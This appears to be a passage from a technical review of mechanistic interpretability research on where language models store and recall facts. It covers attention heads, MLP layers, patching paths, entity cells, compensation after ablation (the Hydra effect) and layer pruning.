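Lv and colleagues report that GPT-2, OPT-1.3B and Llama-2 7B recall a country's capital in three steps. Attention heads first copy the name of the country to the last position. The next MLP layer amplifies the outputs of some heads and cancels those of others. A later MLP layer then shifts the residual stream from the country towards its capital.

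To study the MLPs, they approximated each layer's output as a weighted sum of the attention heads' outputs and the incoming stream, plus a fixed vector. In layer 9 of GPT-2 small, the head that matters most for capitals had the largest weight, at only 0.08. Most of the other heads had negative weights, down to −0.64. The MLP therefore makes the important head stand out mainly by suppressing the other heads.

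In layer 10, the fixed vector does the conversion. Lv and colleagues projected it onto the plane that contains the output directions for the country and the capital. In that plane, it points almost exactly from the country to the capital, with a cosine similarity of 0.946, though a high value is much easier to reach in a plane than in the full space of 768 dimensions. Because the vector is the same for every country, it can't contain the fact that the capital of France is Paris. It can only move the stream away from countries and towards capitals in general, so the information that singles out Paris must come from elsewhere.

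On this reading, the two accounts agree that MLPs at the last token promote the right *kind* of answer and that information about the particular subject arrives through attention. They differ on what the attention heads deliver. In Pythia-2.8B, subject heads deliver attributes such as "Italy", whereas in GPT-2 small the main heads deliver the name of the country itself, and one of them also delivers the capital.

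### Larger and newer models

Chughtai and colleagues found the same types of head in GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, but the types were less distinct in Pythia-6.9B, the largest model. One relation head in that model promoted "basketball" for Michael Jordan and "soccer" for David Beckham while attending only to the relation's tokens. When the researchers blocked those tokens from attending to the subject, the head promoted the same sports for every player. An earlier head had evidently copied information about the player to the relation's tokens. The mechanisms in larger models may therefore be less independent than the additive account suggests.

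In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, MLPs seem to do more than promote the right kind of answer. *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (2025) studied questions with several correct answers, such as naming cities in a country or songs by an artist. Attention promoted all the answers at once, and the MLPs used information about the subject to promote answers and suppress the subject's name. In Pythia-2.8B, by contrast, the direct effect of the last-token MLPs barely depended on the subject.

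A replication on Llama 3.1 8B raises doubts about the method. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025) repeated a 2024 study by Ortu and others, which used the logit lens to track how a known fact competes with a false statement in the prompt. The competition was still visible in the newer model, but almost nothing appeared in the first 15 layers, and about half of the final logit appeared in the last layer. Ablating the heads that seemed most important did not confirm that this model has a few specialized heads like those in the older models. The results don't show whether the method misses such heads or the model spreads the computation across more components.

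Two other studies support parts of the additive account less directly. In *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, Popovič and Färber (2026) trained linear classifiers to identify which of five relations a text expresses, using the outputs of attention heads just before the model gives the answer. In Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, the classifiers were about 90% accurate, compared with 20% for guessing. When they could use only what the heads drew from the subject's last token, accuracy fell to about 65%. Much of the information about the relation therefore reaches the answer's position from other tokens, as one would expect if relation and subject contribute separately. However, a classifier can use information that the model does not use.

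Ou, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?*, trained GPT-2 models on invented biographies and identified a circuit for the new facts, a subset of connections that retains at least 70% of the model's performance. They then tracked the types of attention head in the circuit during training. As the models learned the facts, heads that extract information from the subject, almost absent at first, became more common, while the share of relation heads fell and that of mixed heads stayed about the same.

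### Do attention weights hold facts?

A subject head that promotes "Italy" may only be passing on what early MLP layers added at "Colosseum". To show that a head stores a fact, researchers have to find the association in the head's own weights.

Lv and colleagues did this for the main capital-city head in GPT-2 small. They applied the head's matrices to the input vector for a country's name, before any MLP layer had processed it, and some correct capitals still appeared among the top results. The head was inactive on prompts about which company developed a product, so it seems to specialize in countries. Geva and colleagues had also found that attention weights hold some facts, and this result is good evidence for that, although it comes from a small model and a single relation.

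Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Knowledge Updates*, measured the effect of whole attention layers in newer models. They applied causal tracing to 1,000 prompts in Qwen2.5-7B and found that MLPs had their strongest effect in the middle layers and attention in roughly the first five. They then added up how much of the lost answer each type of layer could restore. Attention accounted for about 30% of the total in Qwen2.5-7B and 10% in Mistral-7B.

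They used these shares to divide an edit between attention and MLP weights, which in Qwen received 30% and 70% of the calculated change. They compared the method with MEMIT, a successor to ROME that edits several MLP layers. After 500 simultaneous edits on a question-answering dataset, the combined method gave the new answer 92.1% of the time in Qwen, compared with 91.1% for MEMIT. In Mistral the figures were 86.2% and 83.6%.

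Liu and colleagues' results don't establish their claim that editing only the MLPs leaves outdated knowledge behind in attention. The successful edits show that attention weights can store a new association, but not that they stored the old one. The tests also measured whether the model gave the new answer, not whether the old one could still be recovered. Early attention at the subject's last token has to combine the tokens of a name such as "Pietro Mennea" before any layer can look up facts about the person, so restoring it could recover the answer even if it stored no facts.

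Choe and colleagues' Qwen results are similarly ambiguous. Restoring early attention outputs recovered much of the answer, but replacing the same layers' outputs with their noisy versions barely reduced recovery. They concluded that the replacement hadn't suppressed attention enough, and a stronger intervention, zeroing the outputs of five layers at a time, confirmed that early attention matters. But redundancy could also explain the first two results, if early attention acts like one input of an OR gate.

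## Patching studies: which layers a fact needs, and which can replace them

Severing early attention in Qwen models has a weak effect, possibly because of redundancy. In a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights, Choe and colleagues found that severing the attention layer with the most concentrated effect cut the recovered probability by only 8%, compared with 84% for the corresponding MLP layer. They suggest that information can pass through attention by other routes. Testing this requires patching many layers together and looking for sets that are sufficient on their own.

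Hochman and colleagues ran this kind of search on whole layers to find which ones must process the subject's tokens before the model can give the attribute. They call a set of layers a minimal attribute-computation path if it is sufficient for the right answer and removing any layer from it makes the model fail to give that answer.

### The search for a path

The example prompt is "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", which the model completes with "German". A second prompt, about Bill Gates, leads to "English" and supplies values that contain no information about Merkel. The search uses two patching operations.

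*Locking* copies the subject's residual stream after one layer into every layer above it. The higher layers still run, but the experimenter discards whatever they add at the subject's tokens.

*Isolating* a set of layers sends Merkel's representation through those layers only. Each one takes its input from the previous layer in the set, and the skipped layers in between receive values from the Gates prompt. If a later token reads the subject at a skipped layer, it gets information about Gates.

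The search then goes as follows:

1. Find the lowest layer at which locking still gives "German". In the example this is layer 9, which becomes the upper limit of the path.
2. Send Merkel's starting vectors straight to the highest layer that still leads to "German". A jump to layer 5 gives "English", but a jump to layer 4 works, so layer 4 joins the path.
3. Jump as far as possible again from the output of layer 4. This time the search reaches layer 8.
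4. Repeat until the path reaches layer 9, or until locking at the newest layer in the path gives "German".

At each step, the model must also still give the answer under locking at layer 9, so that deeper layers can't produce it instead. Each jump is the longest one that succeeds, so removing a layer from the finished path would require a longer jump that has already failed.

To look for an alternative path, Hochman and colleagues repeated the search with the model's last layer as the limit.

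### First paths, alternatives and hybrids

They used Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, and Qwen3 8B, which has 36. For each model they chose 2,000 CounterFact prompts that it completed correctly and whose answer was a single token.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of first path | 5.91 | 7.97 |
| Average layer where first path ends | 4.61 | 7.97 |
| First paths that skip at least one layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
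| Prompts with a different alternative path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Average length of alternative path | 9.47 | 10.47 |
| Average layer where alternative path ends | 13.93 | 18.06 |
| Prompts with a working hybrid path | 35.4% | 32.8% |

The lengths count the starting vectors as a step, so the average first path contains about 4.9 layers in Llama and 7.0 in Qwen. Very few facts needed only one layer, which is good evidence that recall is distributed, at least at the subject's tokens. The paper's title also calls the process non-contiguous, which describes Qwen better than Llama. Two-thirds of Llama's first paths use every layer up to where they end, and the average path skips only 0.7 layers.

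A hybrid path starts with layers from the first path and finishes with layers from the alternative. Llama had an average of 2.75 working hybrids per prompt, and Qwen had 4.13. When a hybrid works, layers from the alternative path can finish a computation that the first path began. Sometimes several layers in one path do the job of a single layer in the other.

The figures of 80.1% and 82.7% count any alternative path that differs from the first, even if the two share layers. If both paths for a fact go through layer 4, damage to layer 4 could still destroy the answer. Totals over all prompts show that alternative paths rely more on deeper layers, but they don't show how much the two paths for any one fact overlap.

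The depth of the alternative paths also depends on the method. A search that always takes the longest jump will tend to find deep layers once the limit is lifted. When Hochman and colleagues gave the skipped layers a held copy of Merkel's representation instead of the Gates values, the paths ended even deeper, at layer 17.73 on average in Llama and 20.87 in Qwen, but their average lengths changed by less than half a layer. The number of layers that a fact needs therefore seems more stable than their depth.

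Hochman and colleagues call their estimate of redundancy a lower bound, because a greedy search with only two limits can miss many paths. They also say it is unclear whether the model uses the deeper layers for this purpose in a normal run. The alternative paths might be leftovers from training that work only when an experimenter forces information through them.

Such alternatives can be expected because there are so many possible circuits. Llama's 32 layers have about 4 billion subsets, and individual connections can be combined into circuits in vastly more ways. With enough candidates, some must produce nearly the same output, and small differences don't change the prediction if the right answer leads by a sufficient margin. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that several circuits with little overlap can reproduce the same behaviour. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports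 experiments in which several circuits reproduced a network's behaviour perfectly. A second path therefore isn't necessarily a backup created by training. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) distinguishes these interchangeable circuits from the Hydra effect, in which other layers compensate after an intervention.

### Is the end of the path enough?

The last layer of a path produces a finished representation of the subject. Hochman and colleagues used four more interventions to test whether the model needs this representation and whether it is enough. The table shows the percentage of prompts on which the model stopped giving the right answer.

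| Intervention at the subject's tokens | Llama, first path | Llama, alternative | Qwen, first path | Qwen, alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gates values in all layers above the path | 99.5 | 95.0 | 99.4 | 94.4 |
| Finished representation above the path, Gates values below | 44.5 | 76.6 | 56.1 | 76.9 |
| Finished representation above the path and in its layers, Gates values in skipped layers | 34.5 | 48.3 | 53.2 | 64.6 |
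| Finished representation in every layer | 37.0 | 62.0 | 62.7 | 78.7 |

The first row shows that the model nearly always reads the subject again after the path has ended. This agrees with what Geva and colleagues found earlier, that attention extracts the attribute in later layers.

In the second row, the finished representation was enough for only 55.5% of Llama's first paths. Hochman and colleagues conclude that the model often uses earlier representations of the subject as well. Interference may also contribute, if the Gates values in the lower layers push the answer towards "English". But in the last row there are no Gates values at the subject's tokens, yet Llama still fails on 37% of prompts and Qwen does worse than in the second row. Interference therefore can't explain all of the failures, although the last test is limited because it gives the lowest layers an input they would never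 normally receive.

A separate test gave more direct evidence that earlier representations matter. The experimenters gave a layer on the path Gates values but restored its correct output at the subject's tokens. If the model still answered correctly, the layer only had to transform the subject's representation. Otherwise, later tokens depended on information read from the subject at that layer. In Llama, 50.1% of first paths and 80.6% of alternatives contained at least one layer of the second kind, compared with 63.8% and 82.4% in Qwen.

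About 15% of all paths needed such a transfer at layer 0. Hochman and colleagues did not expect this, because the attribute should not be available so early. The model may be transferring the subject's name to the later tokens at that layer and doing some of the recall at those tokens.

### Does a needed layer store the fact?

Some of the needed layers may only be assembling the subject's name, especially in Llama, where many first paths run through the lowest layers without a gap.

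If assembling names fully explained path length, the relation should not affect it. Hochman and colleagues found that some broad relations, such as a place's continent, needed fewer layers than specific ones, such as a company's headquarters. But the ranking of relations by path length differed between models and between first and alternative paths. Companies and places also have different kinds of names, so the difference may come from the subjects rather than the relations.

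Research on other tasks gives more reason for caution. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that circuits for different tasks consist largely of the same MLP layers. Removing those layers hurts performance more than removing random components, but the damage is little evidence of what is specific to any one task.

The distinction between storing and processing may also explain why, according to *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, causal tracing does not indicate which layer is best to edit. Hochman and colleagues suggest that an edit can succeed at any necessary step, whether or not the fact is stored there. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) makes the related argument that causal tracing tends to select parts that extract a fact rather than parts that look it up. In its comparison of edited weights, edits guided by causal tracing did change a larger share of the extraction weights.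 But edits with no localization had the same bias, so the choice of location can't be the only cause.

Activation patching can't answer this question, because a patched value also replaces whatever earlier layers contributed. Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, swapped weights instead of activations. They fine-tuned four models with 1.2 to 2.8 billion weights on 1,000 invented sets of facts about films and their casts. They ran the original model on prompts such as "Brad Pitt starred in a movie with", using the fine-tuned weights only at chosen tokens. The original model was not trained on the invented casts, so it can name the right co-star reliably only if the swapped weights supply the information.

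Swapping the weights at the first actor's name and at the last token almost restored the performance of the fully fine-tuned model, measured by whether the right name was among the five most likely answers. Swapping them everywhere except those two places left accuracy near zero. For some models and sentences, swapping them at just one of the two places was enough. A model can therefore add the fact while it processes the name, or recall it at the last token just before answering. Hochman and colleagues patched only the subject's tokens, so their search could not have mapped recall at the last token.

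The two routes could use the same copy of a fact, because the same matrices run at every token. To narrow down the weights involved, Nief and colleagues trained a second model on the same kinds of sentence without the tested facts. They then replaced selected weights in it with those from the model that had learned the facts, at the last token only. In Gemma and Llama, the attention output matrices and the MLPs in the last quarter of the network restored most of the performance.

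This is better evidence of storage than a patching result, because both models had learned the same task but only one had learned the facts. However, the facts were added by fine-tuning, and a model may store these differently from facts it learned in its original training. The separate routes were also weaker when Nief and colleagues trained more gently, and when they used Wikipedia articles about recent films instead of templates.

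### Entity cells

Some evidence suggests that recall depends on far less of the network than a set of layers. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) looked for "entity cells", single MLP neurons that each respond to one subject. The title refers to the "grandmother cell" of neuroscience, a hypothetical neuron that represents one person or thing.

They took 200 popular subjects and recorded every MLP neuron at the last token of each subject's name, in prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump". They put the activations on a common scale, using 399 general prompts as a baseline, and gave each neuron the score

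$$S = \frac{(\text{mean activation})^2}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

A neuron scores highly if it is strongly active for the subject and its activity hardly varies between prompts. The highest-scoring neuron becomes the candidate. In Qwen2.5-7B, 99% of the candidates were in layers 0 to 5, although the search covered all 28 layers.

Yona and colleagues tested whether recall depends on these neurons by multiplying the neurons' activations by negative numbers. When they multiplied the Obama neuron's activation by −3, the recall score for Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.123, while the score for Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. Of the 200 candidates, 131 passed a test of this kind.

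They then tested whether activating one neuron could restore knowledge about a subject whose name was missing from the prompt. They replaced the name in a question with "X", gave X an average representation of many subjects, and activated the neuron. They used 109 questions that the model could answer when the name was included. An answer counted as correct if its first token was among the model's five most likely next tokens. The subject's own neuron restored the answer 63.3% of the time, compared with 1.8% for the average representation alone and 1.8% for a neuron belonging to another subject.

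The comparison with another subject's neuron is important because a neuron can affect answers without holding a particular fact. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, found 12 neurons in a small Qwen model that seemed to matter for questions about capitals. Setting them to zero cut the right answer's lead by 27%, while doing the same to 12 random neurons had almost no effect. But giving the 12 neurons their values from *other* capital questions had almost no effect either. They supplied a nearly constant signal that the model needed for every question, and there was no sign that they held any particular capital. A constant signal can't explain why entity cells restore answers, because another subject's neuron doesn't restore them.

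Different forms of a name usually led to the same neuron. This held for most misspellings and rephrasings of "Barack Obama", for "FBI" and its full name, and for "Paris" in several scripts. These checks cover single examples, but they suggest that the neurons respond to more than one string of letters. The top neuron was also the same in the fine-tuned chat version of the model for 190 of the 200 subjects.

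There are several reasons to doubt that each neuron stands for exactly one subject:

- Japan shares its neuron with the Empire of Japan, Troy with Helen of Troy, and Madrid with the football club Atlético de Madrid. The names in each pair end in the same word, and the method measures activity at the last token. Some of these neurons may respond to a word rather than to a particular person or thing.
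- The main experiments used only two prompts per subject. With about 530,000 neurons to choose from, some could score highly because their two values happened to be close.
- A multiplier of −3 does more than remove a neuron's contribution. It adds the opposite of that contribution, which may also block other ways of recalling the subject. The test shows that the neuron can disrupt recall, but not that recall needs it.
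- When they activated a neuron, Yona and colleagues chose the best strength for each subject, from values as high as 200 times its normal difference from the average. They acknowledge that this could make the results look better than a fixed strength would.

The results were also much weaker in other model families. In Llama 3.1 8B, 40 neurons passed the first test, but only 5 of them could restore knowledge of their subject. OLMo-7B had the best result outside the Qwen family, with 23 out of 37. Qwen3 8B had candidate neurons in its early layers, but the evidence that they mattered was weaker than in Qwen2.5.

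Even a group of neurons that carries the relevant content may not be the only one. Yavuz also studied questions that link two facts, such as a riddle that leads from *The Lion King* to Simba and then to Scar. Copying the values of 12 neurons from a simpler question, whose answer is Simba, changed the model's preferred answer from "Scar" to "Simba". Similar patches worked in 28 of 32 cases across three small models. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group, and in 17 of those 28 cases found two subsets with no neuron in common that could each change the answer. This happened mostly when the original answer had only a small lead, so a small change to either subset may have been enough. These results are evidence that an answer can be changed in several ways, but they do not establish that the model can recall it in several ways.

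### Locality by token position

Knowledge can also appear concentrated in particular tokens. Wang and Xu (2025), in *Functional Abstraction of Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, treat recall as a function (the relation) applied to an input (the subject) to produce an output (the attribute). They ran causal tracing at every token and layer of Llama-2 7B and Mistral 7B on facts such as countries' capitals and fruits' colours, adding noise to the subject's tokens, the relation's tokens or both.

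With noise on the subject, restoration helped most at the subject's tokens, mainly in layers 0 to 14. With noise on the relation, it helped most at the relation's tokens, in layers 0 to 10. With noise on both, it helped most at the last token, in layers 15 to 31. The pattern was the same whether the subject or the relation came first.

Wang and Xu then replaced these values with averages from other prompts. Replacing the subject's values gave the new subject's attribute in 92 to 97% of cases, depending on the relation and the wording. Replacing the relation's values worked in 92 to 95% of cases, replacing those at the last token in at least 99%, and replacing the subject's and relation's values together in 89 to 93%.

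These results are strong evidence of where information is during a run, but Wang and Xu go too far in concluding that the model does not encode knowledge in a distributed manner. The same weights process every token, so a fact can appear at one token while its storage is spread over many layers, and the range they report for the subject covers 15 layers.

Some of this locality also follows inevitably from the experiment's design. Just after the experimenters add noise to the subject, the other tokens are still intact, so restoring them can't help. At the top of the network, the answer depends only on the residual stream at the last token. The change in the middle layers is more informative, and it fits the account of Geva and colleagues.

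### Can a narrow point of access lead to a spread-out store?

A single neuron could be necessary for every fact about a person even if the facts are spread over many layers. Suppose a neuron in layer 2 detects Obama's name and adds a vector that identifies him. Later layers could respond to that vector by adding Hawaii, the Democratic Party and Michelle. Suppressing the neuron would then make the model fail to recall all three facts, but the weights that store them would be unchanged. Yona and colleagues favour an interpretation like this, in which the neurons give access to distributed circuits.

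Alternatively, the neuron itself may store some of the facts. Its output is a vector with thousands of dimensions, so it can contain the directions of several attributes at once. Later attention heads could select one of them according to the relation. Both accounts can explain why activating the neuron restores answers, because the rest of the network still runs afterwards.

One result from Hochman and colleagues gives reason to doubt that a clear identity always comes first. When they inserted representations from each path into another prompt designed to make the model state the subject's name, they recovered the full name in only 12.9% of Llama's first paths and 9.1% of Qwen's. The test may miss identities that the model uses but can't state, so it doesn't rule out entity cells. The strongest evidence for those cells also comes from Qwen2.5-7B, which Hochman and colleagues did not test.

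Combining the two methods would better distinguish the accounts. An experimenter could take a subject for which the model knows several facts, put "X" in the prompt, activate the subject's cell, and lock the representation at X right after the cell's layer. If the cell only identifies the subject, the model should fail to give most of the answers. It should recover them as the lock is moved to later layers, perhaps at different layers for different facts. If the cell's output already contains the attributes, the model should still answer correctly even with the earliest lock.

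Survival would not be conclusive, because attention heads and MLPs at the last token could still supply the facts from their own weights. To test for this, an experimenter could train the model on a new fact about the same subject, then copy either only the cell's output weights or only the later layers' weights into the original model. The original model should gain the fact from the first transfer if the cell stores it, and from the second if the cell only provides access to it.

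## Ablation studies: what happens when heads and layers are removed

Hochman and colleagues found alternative paths by forcing information through them, so their results don't show whether a model ever uses such a path without being forced to. Ablation tests this more directly because it removes a component and lets the rest of the network run freely. If the model still gives the same answer, comparing the intact and ablated runs shows which remaining components changed.

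### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

The best-known early case comes from a task in which the model only has to copy a name from the prompt, not recall a stored fact. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". They measured performance as the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. Across 100,000 sentences, this difference averaged 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

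They traced the behaviour to 26 attention heads. Some of these detect that "John" occurs twice, and others use that information to direct attention away from John. Three "name-mover" heads in layers 9 and 10 then attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. Two more heads attend to the same name but lower its logit.

To check whether they had missed any name movers, Wang and colleagues knocked out the three they had found at once. They replaced each head's output with its average over similar sentences that contained three unrelated names. This average preserves the sentence's grammar but not which name is the answer. The logit difference fell by only 5%, much less than expected given that these three heads had the largest positive direct effects in the model.

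After the knockout, other heads changed their output. Wang and colleagues selected the eight that then had the largest direct effects and called them backup name movers. In an intact run, four of the eight behave much like the name movers, two attend equally to both names, and two attend mainly to John. Of the two heads that normally lower the right name's logit, one lowered it less after the knockout and the other began to raise it.

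A small drop after an ablation is weak evidence that a component is unimportant. Knocking out the name movers caused only a 5% drop, although they do most of the copying in the intact model. Similarly, the same model still did the task well when Wang and colleagues knocked out any single MLP except the first, but it failed completely when they knocked out all the MLPs after the first.

Even with the backup heads included, the list of relevant heads was incomplete. Wang and colleagues removed the same heads from their 26-head circuit and from the full model, then compared the two. Removing random sets of heads, or all the heads of one type, affected both similarly. But a search designed to expose differences found sets whose removal made the logit differences of the circuit and the model diverge by up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. Components outside the circuit could evidently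 still contribute to the model's output.

Compensation can also build up gradually. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten retrieval heads one at a time from Pythia-410M, a model with 410 million weights. As the surviving retrieval heads contributed less, the backup heads responded more strongly, and the heads that normally suppress copying did so less. By the tenth removal, this suppression had almost disappeared.

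### Compensation during factual recall

McGrath and colleagues looked for the same behaviour when a model recalls stored facts. They used a Chinchilla-type model with 32 layers and 7 billion weights, and 1,209 CounterFact prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". For every attention and MLP layer, they measured the direct effect on the logit of the model's top answer by direct logit attribution, and the total effect by resample ablation at the last token. They averaged the total effect over replacements from 15 other prompts because the effect of a single replacement varied a lot.

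For most prompts and layers, the total effect of ablating a layer was smaller than its direct effect. Without compensation, one would expect the total effect to be at least as large, because ablation removes what the layer adds to the answer and may also deprive later layers of information they use. The two measures were also poorly correlated except in the late layers, where few components remain that could compensate.

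To find out where the difference came from, McGrath and colleagues computed every later layer's direct effect twice, once in the intact run and once after the ablation. The compensatory effect of ablating layer $m$ is the sum of the changes:

$$\text{CE}(m) = \sum_{c\ \text{after}\ m}\big[\text{DE}_{\text{ablated}}(c) - \text{DE}_{\text{intact}}(c)\big]$$

Here $c$ runs over all the attention and MLP layers that come after the ablated one. The numbers in this example are invented, and it ignores changes in $\sigma$:

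| Component | Direct effect, intact | Direct effect, attention layer 18 ablated | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention layer 18 | 2.0 | 0 | −2.0 |
| Attention layer 20 | 0.5 | 1.3 | +0.8 |
| Late MLPs | −1.5 | −0.9 | +0.6 |
| Everything else | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0 |
| Logit of the answer | 5.0 | 4.4 | −0.6 |

Layer 18 contributes 2.0 to the logit, but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.6. The compensatory effect is 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4, or 70% of the lost contribution.

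The real model behaved much like this. In the examples McGrath and colleagues plot, ablating one attention layer substantially increased the contribution of a later one, layer 20, while the contributions of the other attention layers hardly changed. Late MLP layers, which usually lower the logit of the top answer, lowered it less. McGrath and colleagues named the increase in the later attention layer's contribution the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads when one was cut off.

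Across the dataset, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit at the middle layers, where compensation was strongest. For every attention layer after layer 13, compensation was smaller on average than the direct effect, so ablation still lowered the logit, but by much less than the direct effect.

In the same experiment, the direct effect of attention layer 23 and the compensation for ablating it each explained 92% of the variance in the other. Theyield of this compensation was therefore very predictable from prompt to prompt, but this does not mean that it restored 92% of the loss. The figure is also not good evidence that another attention layer takes over, because almost all of the response to ablating layer 23 came from MLPs that subtracted less. Attention layers contributed much more of the response when the ablated layer was earlier.

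Wang and colleagues suggested that backup heads result from dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. GPT-2 was trained with dropout, but the Chinchilla-type model was not, so dropout isn't necessary for compensation, though it might strengthen it. Other proposed causes include changes in normalization and what Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, call counterweights, which are components that counteract a signal and do so less when the signal disappears.

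### A second way to read a fact, or a second copy?

The Hydra effect in factual recall does not show that the model stores each fact twice. McGrath and colleagues ablated layers only at the last token, which left everything at the subject's tokens intact. According to Geva and colleagues, attributes such as "Italy" are already in the residual stream at "Colosseum". If so, when one attention layer fails to move "Italy" to the last token, a later one can still read it there.

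The experiment is therefore good evidence that the network can pass a fact on to the answer in several ways. Testing for a second stored copy would also require disabling the layers that first retrieved the fact at the subject's tokens, then checking whether other layers could retrieve it from their own weights.

The results also affect automatic searches for important components. Such a search might ablate each component in turn and keep those with the largest total effects. McGrath and colleagues point out that ranking components this way does not fully reflect how the intact network computes its answer. Compensation is usually incomplete, so the ranking is still somewhat informative, but it will underrate the components that the network compensates for best.

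### Removing whole layers

A layer contains an MLP and often dozens of attention heads, so deleting a layer removes much more of the model than deleting a head. Veit and colleagues had found that image classifiers with skip connections tolerate layer deletions. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) repeated the test on a transformer and found that only the first layer was crucial. Deleting any other layer barely affected how well the model predicted text.

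Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, extended this to four GPT-2 models and four Pythia models, with up to 6.9 billion weights. They either deleted one layer or swapped two neighbouring layers, without retraining, and tested the models on a million tokens of general text. The altered models kept 72 to 95% of the original prediction accuracy. In the middle of the network, swapping two layers did less harm than deleting one, which suggests that the order of some operations matters little.

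GPT-2 models were more robust than Pythia models. Lad and colleagues suspect that dropout made GPT-2 more redundant, but they also note that a GPT-2 layer has fewer weights, so deleting one removes less.

Interfering with the first layer was catastrophic in every model. Lad and colleagues regard this layer as an extension of the step that turns tokens into vectors. Without it, the later layers receive inputs unlike any in their training, and could fail even if all their stored facts were intact. The failure therefore doesn't show that the first layer holds most of the knowledge.

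Every form of ablation has this problem to some degree. Resample ablation avoids unnatural values in the replaced component, but the combination with the rest of the model's activations can still be unnatural. If an attention layer's output on the Honus Wagner prompt is replaced with its output on a prompt about Angela Merkel's mother tongue, the residual stream contains a mixture that no ordinary text would produce. Later layers may react to the mixture as well as to the missing information. This can make a component look more important than it is, whereas self-repair makes it look less important.

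Average scores can also hide the effects of removing a layer. Most words in general text don't depend on a particular fact, so removing a layer that some facts need could have little effect on the overall score. Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, trained a small model on number sequences and then corrupted some of the numbers in its input. Disabling all eight attention heads in one layer left accuracy close to normal on average across the layers they tried, but that average could hide an exception like the first layer.

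### How much can go before knowledge does?

Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, removed layers to study where models store knowledge. They reasoned that if a model still answers questions without a layer, that layer's weights are not needed to store the knowledge the answers require.

For each number of layers to remove, the researchers looked for the block that changed the residual stream least. They measured the change as the angle between the stream entering the block and the stream leaving it, at the last token of many texts. They removed the block with the smallest angle, connected the layers on either side, and usually trained the model a little more on web text to repair the join. The removed blocks tended to be deep in the network but rarely included the last layer, whose output differed sharply from its input.

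In tests of seven models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers many subjects, accuracy stayed nearly flat as more layers were removed, then dropped suddenly to the 25% expected from guessing. The drop came after the removal of about 45 to 55% of the layers in Llama-2 models, 35% in Mistral 7B, 25% in Phi-2 and 20% in Qwen models. Further training after the removal helped only modestly, and accuracy stayed nearly flat over the same range without it, so the models can't simply have relearned the answers.

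If each deep layer held many facts stored nowhere else, accuracy should have declined steadily. Gromov and colleagues think the shallow layers probably play a critical role in storing knowledge. This agrees with the paths that Hochman and colleagues mapped, which ended on average within about the first half of the network, even when the search could use every layer. But the flat region would also appear if the deep layers held facts that other layers could supply too. Gromov and colleagues leave open whether models store knowledge mainly in the shallow and middle layers or spread it throughout.

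Multiple-choice questions are also a lenient test, because the model only has to prefer the right option to three others, and a weakened memory may be enough for that. Completing "The Colosseum is in the country of" is harder, because the model has to give "Italy" a higher probability than every other token in its vocabulary.

The sudden collapse is hard to explain as the loss of particular facts. The models that received further training got gradually worse at predicting ordinary text, with no sudden drop at the same point. The pruned models may have lost a skill that all the questions require, such as linking an answer to its letter, rather than thousands of facts at once.

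Other abilities suffered much sooner. In Llama-2-70B, removing any layers lowered scores on grade-school mathematics and on a test of common-sense reasoning. The length of the answers alone is not a good explanation. Gromov and colleagues considered whether small errors might build up as the model writes out its reasoning, but when they had it do so on MMLU, accuracy again stayed fairly flat.

Newer work confirms that robustness depends on the task. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) found sharp drops in mathematics performance after deleting middle or deep layers from models such as Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026), removing one layer from a model with 7 or 8 billion weights could sharply reduce its scores in mathematics and programming. Removing some early layers in Qwen or some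 deeper layers in Llama had little effect, and the layers whose removal did the most damage differed between models and tasks.

### Removing many heads at once

Removing components one at a time can miss damage that appears only when several are gone. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (October 2026) searched for groups of attention heads whose removal makes a model write like a person with aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain damage. The model had to retell the story of Cinderella or explain how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. A classifier trained mainly on transcripts of people with and without aphasia evaluated the results.

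The search had three steps:

1. Knock out each head alone, and rank the heads by how aphasic the answer becomes.
2. Knock out the top heads together, adding one at a time, until the classifier's probability for the target type of aphasia passes 50%.
3. Put back any heads that turn out not to be needed.

In 11 models from four families, the search found 54 sets of heads, or lesions, that produced the intended impairment when knocked out. Fifty of these sets contained at least two heads, and the largest contained 578. No single head from any of those 50 sets reproduced the impairment when knocked out alone.

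This result follows mostly from the method, as the paper acknowledges. The search stops as soon as it finds a set of heads that works, so it would have stopped at one head if one had been enough. The result also doesn't require compensation, because many small effects could add up until they cross the 50% threshold, as in a network that is distributed but not redundant.

Restoring the heads' normal outputs while the model read the prompt was more informative. Restoring all the heads removed the targeted impairment in 53 of the 54 lesions. In a typical lesion, restoring a single head was also enough to remove it for 83% of the heads tried. But restoring one head mostly broke the answer in a different way. The classifier judged 80% of the resulting answers to be machine-like nonsense and only 13% to be normal speech.

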